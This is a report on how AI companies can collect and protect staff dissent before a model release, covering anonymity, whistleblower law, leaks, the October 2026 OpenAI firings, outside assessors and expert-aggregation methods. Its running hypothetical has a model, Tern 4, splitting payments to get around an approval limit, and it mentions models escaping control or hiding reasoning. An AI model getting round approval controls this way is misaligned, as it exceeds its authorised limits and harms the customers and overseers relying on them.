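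By September 2026, more current employees were speaking under their own names. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned over the dangers of AI, one colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." A longer version of their story in The Irish Times names employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who then voiced their fears in public. Others urged executives to pause development.

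Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the reporters that people had long kept quiet because they were scared of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". This is closer to the fear of being labelled that came up in the 2003 interviews than to the fear of losing a job. The fear of seeming extreme may have weakened once respected colleagues spoke, although OpenAI's dismissals in October may have revived fears of retaliation.

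A release panel still needs to protect its members. The people who spoke publicly were probably among the least afraid, and most of their statements were about AI in general, which may be easier to criticise than a filter built by a close colleague.

Some staff are also organising. The Irish Times reported that Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, had announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. An employee with many allies is harder to punish than one who objects alone. But people who organise together hear one another's opinions, so their written views are less independent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace four days after Coxon's announcement. Employees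 may have taken this as a sign that speaking up works, though it isn't clear how much either man was responding to staff.

### Named, confidential and anonymous views

A company can let the decision-maker see who wrote each view, let only the facilitator know, or collect the views without anyone knowing who wrote them. The table compares these options mostly by reasoning, because the research on silence doesn't test them against one another for a release decision.

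| | Named | Confidential | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the author | The decision-maker and the facilitator | The facilitator | Nobody |
| Candour | Lowest, if the author fears a superior | Higher, if the author trusts the facilitator | Potentially highest, if the author believes nobody can trace the form |
| Credibility | The decision-maker can weigh the author's experience | The facilitator can confirm that the author has first-hand knowledge | Readers can judge only the content |
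| Follow-up questions | Direct, but they can turn into pressure | Through the facilitator | Only through a two-way anonymous mailbox |
| Abuse | A superior can retaliate | The facilitator can leak a name or give in to pressure to reveal it | Someone can submit several forms, invent facts or settle a score |

The confidential view is probably the best default for a release panel. The decision-maker will often need to ask a dissenter which version of the model failed, whether the failure happened again, or something similar. A facilitator can pass on the question and return the answer within hours. The facilitator can also ask everyone who worked on the test the same question, which avoids the one-sided follow-up in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey.

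Anonymous views are hard to collect. If an employee fills in a web form on a company laptop, the company's computer logs may record who sent it. The facilitator could put 12 one-time codes in a box and let each panel member draw one, which would prevent duplicate forms without recording who has which code. But the company would also need a system that its own administrators can't search. An anonymous route may be worth this trouble for someone who distrusts the facilitator, so it makes sense as a backup.

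Some people will want to sign their views because they think it makes their argument stronger or because they want the credit. But letting them sign from the start can expose the people who don't. If nine of 12 members support the release and sign, and three object and don't, the decision-maker can work out the objectors' names by elimination. The facilitator can avoid this by withholding all the names until the decision-maker has read every view. After that, any author can come forward. This also prevents the decision-maker from dismissing a view because a junior employee wrote it.

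Deutsch and Gerard's participants had no boss to fear, so the modest effect of anonymity in their experiment doesn't show how much anonymity matters when the person reading a dissent controls the writer's career.

### How a comment can identify its author

Removing a name from a form doesn't always hide its author. Suppose Tern 4's panel has 12 members, and the engineer writes, "In the split-payment test, the model got around the approval limit twice. We shouldn't release it." A decision-maker who knows nothing else has a one in 12 chance, or about 8%, of guessing the author. But only two people ran the split-payment test, and anyone who knows this has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

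Knowing the two people can raise the chance further. If the engineer has a reputation for caution and seems three times as likely as her colleague to object, the decision-maker would put the chance that she wrote the dissent at 75%. This is also a problem for her colleague, because the decision-maker would see a 25% chance that he opposed the release when he may support it.

The sample form makes this worse because respondents start by describing what work they did and on which version of the model. The facilitator needs this information to judge how much the person knows, but a decision-maker could probably use it to identify the respondent even without a name. The decision-maker therefore shouldn't see complete forms from people who need protection.

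The most valuable comments are often the easiest to trace, because a fact that only one or two people know makes the author easy to identify. A rule that the facilitator may pass on only comments that at least five people could have written would protect everyone, but it would remove much of what the panel was meant to find.

### Protecting authors, and what it costs

The facilitator can protect the engineer in several ways. For the table, suppose that five panel members tested the model's permissions in some way, including the two who ran the split-payment test.

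| What the facilitator does | Possible authors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the comment as written | 2 | Exposes both testers |
| Changes "the split-payment test" to "a test of permissions" | 5 | Hides the detail needed to fix the fault |
| Adds the test result to the evidence file, sends it to the whole panel and invites new comments | 12 | Takes a few more days |
| Lists facts and verdicts separately | 2 for the fact, 12 for the verdict | Makes it harder to see which facts led to which verdict |

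Listing facts and verdicts separately is usually the best place to start. Reporting test results is part of an engineer's job, and few managers would punish her for it. Writing "We shouldn't release it" is riskier for her, but when that verdict is listed apart from her test result, any panel member could have written it. This protects her less if there is only one alarming result and one objection, because readers will connect the two.

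If there is time, it is better to add the result to the evidence file. The facilitator can ask every test team for results that didn't make it into the file, so the request doesn't single out the payment testers. The other panel members can then take the fault into account, and some may come to share the objection. But this doesn't help an evaluator who has only a suspicion and no result to add.

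Writing style can also reveal who wrote a comment, especially in a small team where everyone reads everyone else's messages. The facilitator can reword the comments, but may introduce mistakes or make a forceful objection sound mild. Each commenter should therefore check the new wording, which might take ten minutes each.

The author should know how well the facilitator can protect her anonymity. The facilitator could tell the engineer, "Two people could have written this. Would you like me to send it as it is, make it less specific, or leave it out?" She might choose to leave it out, and the company would lose the objection. That loss matters, but a company that promises secrecy it can't provide will probably get fewer honest answers next time.

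The facilitator also has to be able to refuse a chief executive who asks for a name, which is hard for someone who reports to the head of the launch. A company could instead have the facilitator report to the board, which would also approve the facilitator's pay and any dismissal. This costs money, and a facilitator far from the technical work may not realise that mentioning a particular test could identify an author because only two people ran it. The facilitator can ask each author which details would identify them.

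### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting. It protects staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many members of a release panel would qualify, though perhaps not all.

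The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

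Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken, and tell officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. The monthly updates are useful because they address employees' belief that reporting is futile, as well as their fear of retaliation. But a company can finish and release a model before the first update is due.

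Whether SB 53 protects an ordinary "do not release" opinion depends on the reasons for it. Three views on Tern 4 illustrate the difference:

- "The biology filter let through instructions that could help someone make a weapon capable of killing hundreds of people." SB 53 probably protects an evaluator who reports this to a superior, if the tests support it.
- "The model can make payments without approval." SB 53 probably doesn't protect this, because the likely losses are far below $1 billion.
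- "We tested for only a week, and I'm not comfortable with that." This is probably too vague to count as a specific danger.

The last view might still qualify if the company had promised more in its safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, so an employee who reasonably believed that the company had skipped a test the framework required could be reporting a violation. This will help less often if the framework is loose. It is also uncertain how courts will interpret "specific and substantial danger", and a careful evaluator may not want to be the first to test it in court.

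It is also unclear whether a view sent only to the facilitator counts as a protected report, because the facilitator may not be the author's superior and may have no power to investigate. A company can reduce this doubt by employing the facilitator directly and giving that person written authority to investigate safety concerns.

The European Union takes a broader but softer approach. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". The examples of such a culture include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models) and giving risk assessors enough independence. They also include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and not retaliating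 against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

A "do not release" opinion about such a risk clearly challenges a decision, even if its author only thinks the testing was too short, so the code goes further than SB 53 here. But the code gives these as examples of what a healthy culture might look like, and it doesn't give an employee who loses a promotion a right to sue. Its example about retaliation also concerns information given to the authorities, so it doesn't directly cover a form sent to a facilitator.

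Most employment in California is "at will", so an employer can generally dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An engineer who objects to a launch because of faulty payment controls may therefore have no legal protection unless her company promises it. The company could write into her contract that nobody may use a panel view against her in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. It could also require someone outside her chain of command to approve any dismissal or demotion in the year after she gives her view. It would then take longer to remove some employees who perform badly, and a few might write a critical form hoping to protect their jobs.

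## Dissent when the evidence is confidential

Panel members need to see the evidence to judge it. If the engineer who tested Tern 4's payment controls isn't allowed to read the results for its biology filter, her rating of that filter is a guess. But each extra reader could leak the results or have them stolen, and AI companies have real secrets, such as model designs that competitors would copy and lists of requests that get past a filter.

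Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) similarly argues that outside testers can make a useful first assessment by questioning a model without seeing how it works inside, but need deeper access to search for deception.

Suppose each person who reads the evidence for a given release has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, through carelessness or on purpose. With a panel of 12, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹², or 1.2%. With 200 readers it is 18%, and with 3,000 it is 95%. The one in 1,000 is invented, but the way the risk rises with the number of readers explains why security staff worry much more about company-wide access than about small groups. Most panel members will also have worked on the model and already know much of the evidence. If only four of the 12 are new readers, the panel adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a leak.

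The written views themselves may be a bigger risk, because the facilitator's file would list a model's weaknesses in one place and in plain English. Normally they are scattered across test logs and people's memories.

### Leaks and break-ins

A case at OpenAI suggests that the danger is real. In October 2026, the US Justice Department said federal agents had arrested an engineer who worked at OpenAI and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report, a court filing alleges that he had also used an AI tool for staff to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, but they concern someone who already had an employee's access.

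According to the same report, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but they can now use AI agents to search it. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the repository. OpenAI said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository doesn't contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave.

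Outsiders have also gained access to staff discussions. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that independent researchers found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a hacker took details of the company's technology from a staff discussion forum, though not from the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Anthropic may have had a similar problem. In late October 2026 a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had accessed Slack channels where Anthropic employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

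Security firms have a reason to make their discoveries sound dramatic, and many of the other sources are unnamed. Even so, a company would be unwise to collect dissent in an ordinary Slack channel or shared document.

None of these accounts involves someone who leaked evidence after being asked to review a release. Withholding test results from a few evaluators would do little to protect a repository that any engineer with access can search. A company with weak security should fix that first. If it withheld the results instead, it would lose the evaluators' judgment and probably its secrets too.

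### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating a leak. Its security team called in the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report.

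OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. Some of them had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. OpenAI fired all three about a week later, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

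Two of the three had reasons to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning, and Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for such an agreement. Wang, the third, had signed the July petition for slower AI development.

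OpenAI first said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 9 October its research leaders added that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. They said the firings were not about raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

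All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Each has described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says a manager told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to him, he removed company secrets from his own proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt, and OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.
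- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says that she opened one sensitive message by mistake, through access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier, and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three also deny in their letter being the source of The Information's story, and say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and executives. Greenblatt, too, denies leaking confidential information to the publication.

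The public statements don't include what information the researchers allegedly shared, with whom, or which rule this broke. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI these questions on 29 October and requested answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

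The accounts are partly compatible. The researchers may have broken a rule about approved apps without leaking a secret, and OpenAI may have acted because it feared a leak. Perhaps OpenAI would still have treated less outspoken employees more gently. This is harder to settle because the chats were set to disappear, and the deleted messages might have proved either side right. Korbak calls that setting a basic security practice, and it does limit what a phone thief can read, but it also left the researchers with less evidence to defend themselves.

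The dismissals could frighten other staff whichever account is true. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. His claim is second-hand and he has a grievance, but employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it themselves.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, although he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner also said he had earlier received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about security. OpenAI denied firing him for raising security concerns.

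A company can reduce this fear without giving up its secrets. Before panel members read anything, it can tell them in writing what they may discuss, with whom and in which app. If it later accuses a member of breaking those rules, it can put the accusation in writing so that the member can answer it.

### OpenAI's terms for outside assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators could give staff with doubts someone independent to talk to, but the terms of the agreements make this difficult.

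OpenAI approves which employees Apollo's assessors may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An OpenAI evaluator who is not on the list therefore can't raise a doubt with Apollo in confidence. The assessors also have no access to the company's internal Slack, where they might have seen staff disagreeing.

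Under terms quoted by the blogger thezvi, Apollo can't publish information from its talks with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can also request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions and disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something.

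Suppose an evaluator tells Apollo that her team dropped a test because they ran out of time. If OpenAI declines to attest to this, Apollo can look for other evidence, but the best evidence may be a Slack conversation that it can't read. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, and readers would learn little. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to accept the publication of every rumour. Apollo could help readers judge the rule's effect by publishing how many statements it submitted and how many OpenAI declined to confirm.

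The projects are also limited in time and scope. Apollo has a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only staff use, which are the ones outsiders know least about. METR will study misaligned behaviour in one large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey. thezvi points out that none of the four projects is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

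Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said such interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, he asked colleagues why auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, which is useful mostly when the assessor already knows whom to ask for. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second project in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. This project would be much closer to what a release panel does.

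Anthropic has announced broader access for METR, including office space and internal tools. According to the Journal, Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Staff can follow a list of exceptions like this more easily than a list of approved people, because they can check in advance whether a particular fact falls under an exception.

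### Written objections in court

A company's lawyers may dislike written dissent even if nobody leaks it. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. If Tern 4 made a large payment without approval, the customer's lawyers would ask for everything written about the payment controls. They would find that an engineer had reported the fault before launch, which would help them argue that the company knew about it.

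Such demands can be very broad and can reach people outside the company. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called the Midas Project, said he received a legal demand for every text, email and document relating to OpenAI's governance and investors "in the broadest sense permitted" (Fortune, *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law*, 2025). An outside group that received staff concerns could face a similar demand.

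Google has shown how a company can try to avoid creating evidence. For years, many of its employees' chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting, and a training programme called "Communicate with Care" encouraged staff to copy lawyers into sensitive emails. In a lawsuit brought by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had not kept chats it should have. He told jurors that they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and they found against the company. In the US government's case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the same habits in 2024. He imposed no penalty for them but warned that Google might not avoid one next time.

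Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant records, so it can't safely plan to collect objections and delete them at that point.

Sending the forms through a lawyer would not reliably keep them secret either. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers to a company's lawyer, but held that it doesn't protect the underlying facts. The customer's lawyers could therefore question the engineer under oath about what she saw in the test. Federal courts in California also ask whether a document's primary purpose was legal advice, and a panel form is mainly meant to help decide on a launch. The company might also lose any privilege by showing the forms to an outside assessor.

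Lawyers could reasonably advise managers to discuss doubts aloud instead. That would leave fewer damaging documents, but probably still some, because worried employees write things down anyway. According to Frenkel and colleagues, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face break-in, warning that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Reporters later saw these messages. The warning would have looked less damaging if the reply had given a technical reason for going ahead or described an extra safeguard.

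A record of objections and careful answers can help a company show that it took reasonable care, but poor answers can make the record very damaging. Drafting advice won't remove that risk, though lawyers can help by asking panel members to separate what they saw from what they suspect. "In two of 40 runs, the model split a payment" is more useful to the decision-maker than "this will be a disaster", and easier to defend in court. The lawyers shouldn't edit the views, because making them safe to read in court may remove the objection.

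### Information that could move a share price

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed on the stock market, and Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic plan very large share offerings. At a listed company, knowing that several evaluators oppose a major launch could be valuable to an investor. A panel member who sells shares because of it, or tells a friend who does, may break insider trading law. The company can forbid panel members to trade until the decision is public. This limits their freedom, so the facilitator should tell them about it before they agree to take part.

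Listed companies in the United States must also follow Regulation FD, which restricts them from giving important unpublished information to selected investors and analysts. The rule allows disclosure to people who have expressly agreed to keep the information confidential, so it shouldn't prevent a company from showing evidence to an outside assessor who has signed such an agreement.

None of this lets a company forbid staff to contact regulators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to it. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements could penalise staff for making such reports, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right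 to raise issues with any government agency and that it had updated its documents. A panel's confidentiality agreement should state plainly that members may still contact regulators, so that they don't need a lawyer to find this out.

### When secrecy is justified

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years before resigning, argues that people making dangerous decisions should seek as broad and legitimate an authority for them as they can. He accepts that the risk of information reaching an enemy sometimes limits this. But he says this risk should not be a "trump card", and that anyone citing it should at least have a specific threat model based on active intelligence.

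This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold evidence. For Tern 4, a security officer could explain that publishing the requests that got past the biology filter would help someone repeat the attack. The officer would find it much harder to name a comparable danger in telling 12 employees that the filter failed on one request in 20. The main danger may be embarrassment if the figure leaks, which is a poor reason to keep it from people whose job is to assess the filter.

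Security staff could fairly answer that they often can't identify an attacker in advance. Few people would have predicted that researchers would use one company's model to break into another's accounts. Requiring active intelligence about a particular enemy therefore seems too strict. It is more practical to ask the officer to explain what information is at risk, how someone could obtain it, what harm they could do with it, and why limited access wouldn't be enough.

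Saunders also suggests consulting people about hypothetical situations before they arise. A company that can't reveal a model's new design could ask its staff, months earlier, "Would you release a model whose reasoning we can't read, if it passed all our behavioural tests?" Their answers would reveal nothing about the model, and they would be harder to dismiss as a reaction to one team's launch. But the real case will differ from the hypothetical, and someone has to decide whether the differences matter. The company should therefore ask at least a few people who have seen the design about the real case.

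### Ways to give the panel access

A company can limit access in several ways without leaving the panel to guess.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A cleared panel | Keeps the full evidence among a few people | The views of anyone without clearance |
| Tiered evidence summaries | Hides designs and working attacks from most readers | Details that the summary's writer thought unimportant |
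| A secure reading room | Makes copying and remote theft harder | Time, and some privacy if the company logs who reads what |
| A sealed record opened by the board | Protects the views from early leaks and later changes | Influence on the decision, if nobody reads them beforehand |
| A named outside recipient | Makes it harder for the company to bury a concern | Some control over the company's secrets |

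The simplest remedy is a panel of people with security clearance, but they are often the people closest to the launch. The company should clear a few outsiders in advance, since checks may take longer than the time left before a release. If security staff refuse or withdraw someone's clearance, they should give the facilitator a reason, because a manager could otherwise use clearance to remove a sceptic.

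Tiered summaries are probably the best default, and Anthropic already shares its Risk Reports in more and less redacted versions. For Tern 4, everyone on the panel could learn that the filter stopped 19 of 20 test requests and roughly what kind of request got through, but only specialists would see the request itself. But everyone else would then have to rely on whoever wrote the summary. Two panel members who have full access and didn't work on the filter could compare the summary with the original results and tell the others whether it is fair, without saying whether they would release the model.

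In a secure reading room, people read on computers that can't copy files or connect to the internet. They can also fill in their forms there, which keeps the most sensitive comments off the company's ordinary network. People can still remember what they read, and the room itself can have weaknesses, as the recording device at OpenAI showed.

A sealed record is useful after something has gone wrong. The facilitator gives the board's secretary a copy of every form before the decision, and the board opens the copies if there is a serious incident or a dispute about what staff said. Nobody can then quietly rewrite an objection. But a court can still demand the record, and a warning can't help prevent an accident if nobody reads it beforehand, so the decision-maker needs at least a summary before deciding.

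The company could name an outside assessor, such as METR, to receive confidential dissent. It would tell staff the recipient's name, the approved channel, and the categories of information that staff can't share. It would also promise not to ask the recipient who had made contact. Staff would then know which conversations were allowed, which is the question the three researchers and OpenAI now disagree about. The company would have to trust the recipient's security, and some companies will reasonably refuse to share details of their designs with outsiders.

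These remedies work best together. All 12 members of Tern 4's panel could read the summary, and the four with clearance could read the full results in a reading room. The form would need one more question: "What did you need to see but couldn't?" If five members answer that they couldn't judge the biology filter, the facilitator should report seven ratings of it instead of 12, and the decision-maker can ask whether some of the five could get clearance before the launch.

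## Combining the views and holding the meeting

When the deadline for Tern 4 passes, the facilitator has 12 completed forms, and the chief executive may have an hour to spend on them. Sending only an average of the answers can hide the objection that the company was trying to find, and which kind of average the facilitator uses can determine the decision before anyone has discussed it.

### Twelve estimates of one risk

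Suppose the form also asked staff to estimate the chance of a serious incident within 90 days of launch. From lowest to highest, the answers are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 20 and 35%. The facilitator could combine them in at least three ways.

The median is halfway between the sixth and seventh answers, or 2.5%. The mean is the total, 79, divided by 12, or 6.6%. The third method, the geometric mean of the odds, first converts each answer to odds, so 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. The facilitator multiplies the 12 odds together and takes the twelfth root, which gives 0.034. Converted back to a probability, this is 0.034 ÷ 1.034, or 3.3%. The method's appeal is that it treats a move from 1% to 2% as about as large as a move from 10% to 18%, because both roughly double the odds.

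The table shows how each figure responds when a few people answer differently.

| Method | Actual answers | If the two highest had both been 5% | If one of the 1% answers had been 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Mean | 6.6% | 2.8% | 6.5% |

The median would be 2.5% whether the two worried people had written 5% or 95%. The mean does reflect their answers, which make up 55 of the 79 points being averaged, but it wrongly suggests that the whole panel is moderately worried. Ten members think the risk is lower than the mean of 6.6%, and two think it is at least three times as high. The geometric mean can be pulled down a long way by one person who is very confident that the risk is low. If anyone answers 0%, it is zero, whatever the other 11 believe.

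These differences can determine whether a company delays a release. Suppose a serious incident would cost $100 million, and a short delay to fix the payment controls would cost $5 million and remove the risk. The expected loss from launching now is $2.5 million using the median, $3.3 million using the geometric mean and $6.6 million using the mean. A chief executive who saw only the mean would pay for the delay, but one who saw only the median or only the geometric mean would launch.

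### Why two people are so worried

No formula can determine whether 20% and 35% are mistakes, because that depends on why the two people wrote them. Here are two possible explanations for the 12 numbers.

In the first case, the 20% estimate comes from the engineer who saw Tern 4 split a payment to get under the approval limit. She puts the chance of an unapproved payment at 25% and thinks most such payments would be serious. The 35% estimate comes from an incident responder who knows nobody can switch off payments at weekends. Neither fact was in the evidence file. When the other ten learn both, they may decide their own estimates were far too low, and the median might rise from 2.5% to 12%.

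In the second case, the engineer tested an old version, and the payments team has since fixed the fault. The incident responder thought that "a serious incident" included any customer complaint. Once these mistakes are clear, the two lower their estimates to 2% and 3%, and the median falls slightly, to 2%.

The first answers are the same in both cases, but the final medians differ by a factor of six. This is the main reason to show everyone at the meeting each estimate and the reasoning behind it. A facilitator who dropped the two high answers as outliers would do little harm in the second case but a lot in the first.

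The two may instead have the same information as the others but trust the safeguards less after looking at the same tests. Discussion may not resolve the disagreement, and the decision-maker should then see that the panel remains split.

The facilitator should group the written reasons by topic, keep every distinct one, and mark those that rest on something the writer saw. The summary can include how many people raised each concern, but that number shouldn't determine the order. Otherwise the list might begin with "time pressure (seven members)" and end with "split payments (one member)", even though split payments are the problem the company can fix.

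### Three ways to exchange views

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than an ordinary meeting would produce. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version, which goes roughly like this:

1. Each member writes down, anonymously, which issues matter.
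2. The facilitator turns these into a questionnaire, and each member answers it with numerical estimates.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers.
4. Members revise their estimates. Those outside the quartiles may have to explain, still anonymously, why they disagree with most of the panel.
5. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle, and takes the mean or median of the final round.

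For Tern 4, the quartiles are 1.5% and 4.5%. The members who answered 5%, 20% and 35% would have to give reasons, and so would the three who answered 1%. This is a good feature of the method, because an unusually low estimate of a risk needs as much justification as an unusually high one.

Members of a Delphi panel never talk to each other, while participants in the nominal group technique talk only at set points. Dunham's *Nominal Group Technique* (1998) gives four steps. Everyone first writes down ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time for a shared list, discuss each idea on it, and vote in private on which matter most. A guide from the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture forbids discussion while the group is making the list, and recommends the technique for evening out differences in status and talkativeness. A version from the University of Kentucky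 adds a second silent ranking.

The final vote is a weakness for a release panel. If 12 people vote for their five biggest worries, a fault that only two of them have seen may not make the list. The technique seems better suited to a later question where everyone can judge all the options, such as which of eight possible fixes to make first.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines parts of both methods. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, and its developers later tested it in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it.

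Members first investigate a question without consulting each other, though they may use any source and talk to anyone outside the panel. To estimate the probability of an event, each member gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess, in that order because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The range also shows how sure a member is, which a single number can't. Someone who answers 2% but could imagine 30% is much less sure than someone who answers 2% and wouldn't go above 3%.

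When estimating a quantity, members also say how confident they are that their range contains the true value, and the analyst rescales the ranges to the same confidence level so they can be compared. Suppose an evaluator expects 30 of 1,000 malicious requests to get past a filter, gives a range of 24 to 60, and is 60% sure of it. To turn this into an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80 ÷ 60, which gives 22 to 70. The evaluator can correct the new range in the second round if it looks wrong to her.

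The facilitator then shows the panel a graph of all the estimates, labelled with code names, and members discuss why they differ. Members should check whether they understood the question the same way, test each other's reasoning and share evidence. Hemming and colleagues are clear that consensus isn't the aim. Each member then makes a second estimate in private, and the analyst averages the second estimates.

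In one example, a group of experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the other expert, code-named LouLou, guessed so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, LouLou and two others changed their estimates, and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

The median would have been 0.5 or lower even before any discussion, which was a sensible result here. But it would have been the same if LouLou had been right. Hemming and colleagues advise keeping outliers and asking about them, and removing only those that are clearly impossible.

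IDEA is probably the best model of the three for a release panel, because members write first, talk, and then write again. But a group usually takes two to six weeks, plus preparation, to answer up to 30 questions, which is too slow for a release panel. A panel with three or four questions and members in one building might finish in two or three days, but members would have less time between rounds to check a surprising claim.

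### The evidence for Delphi

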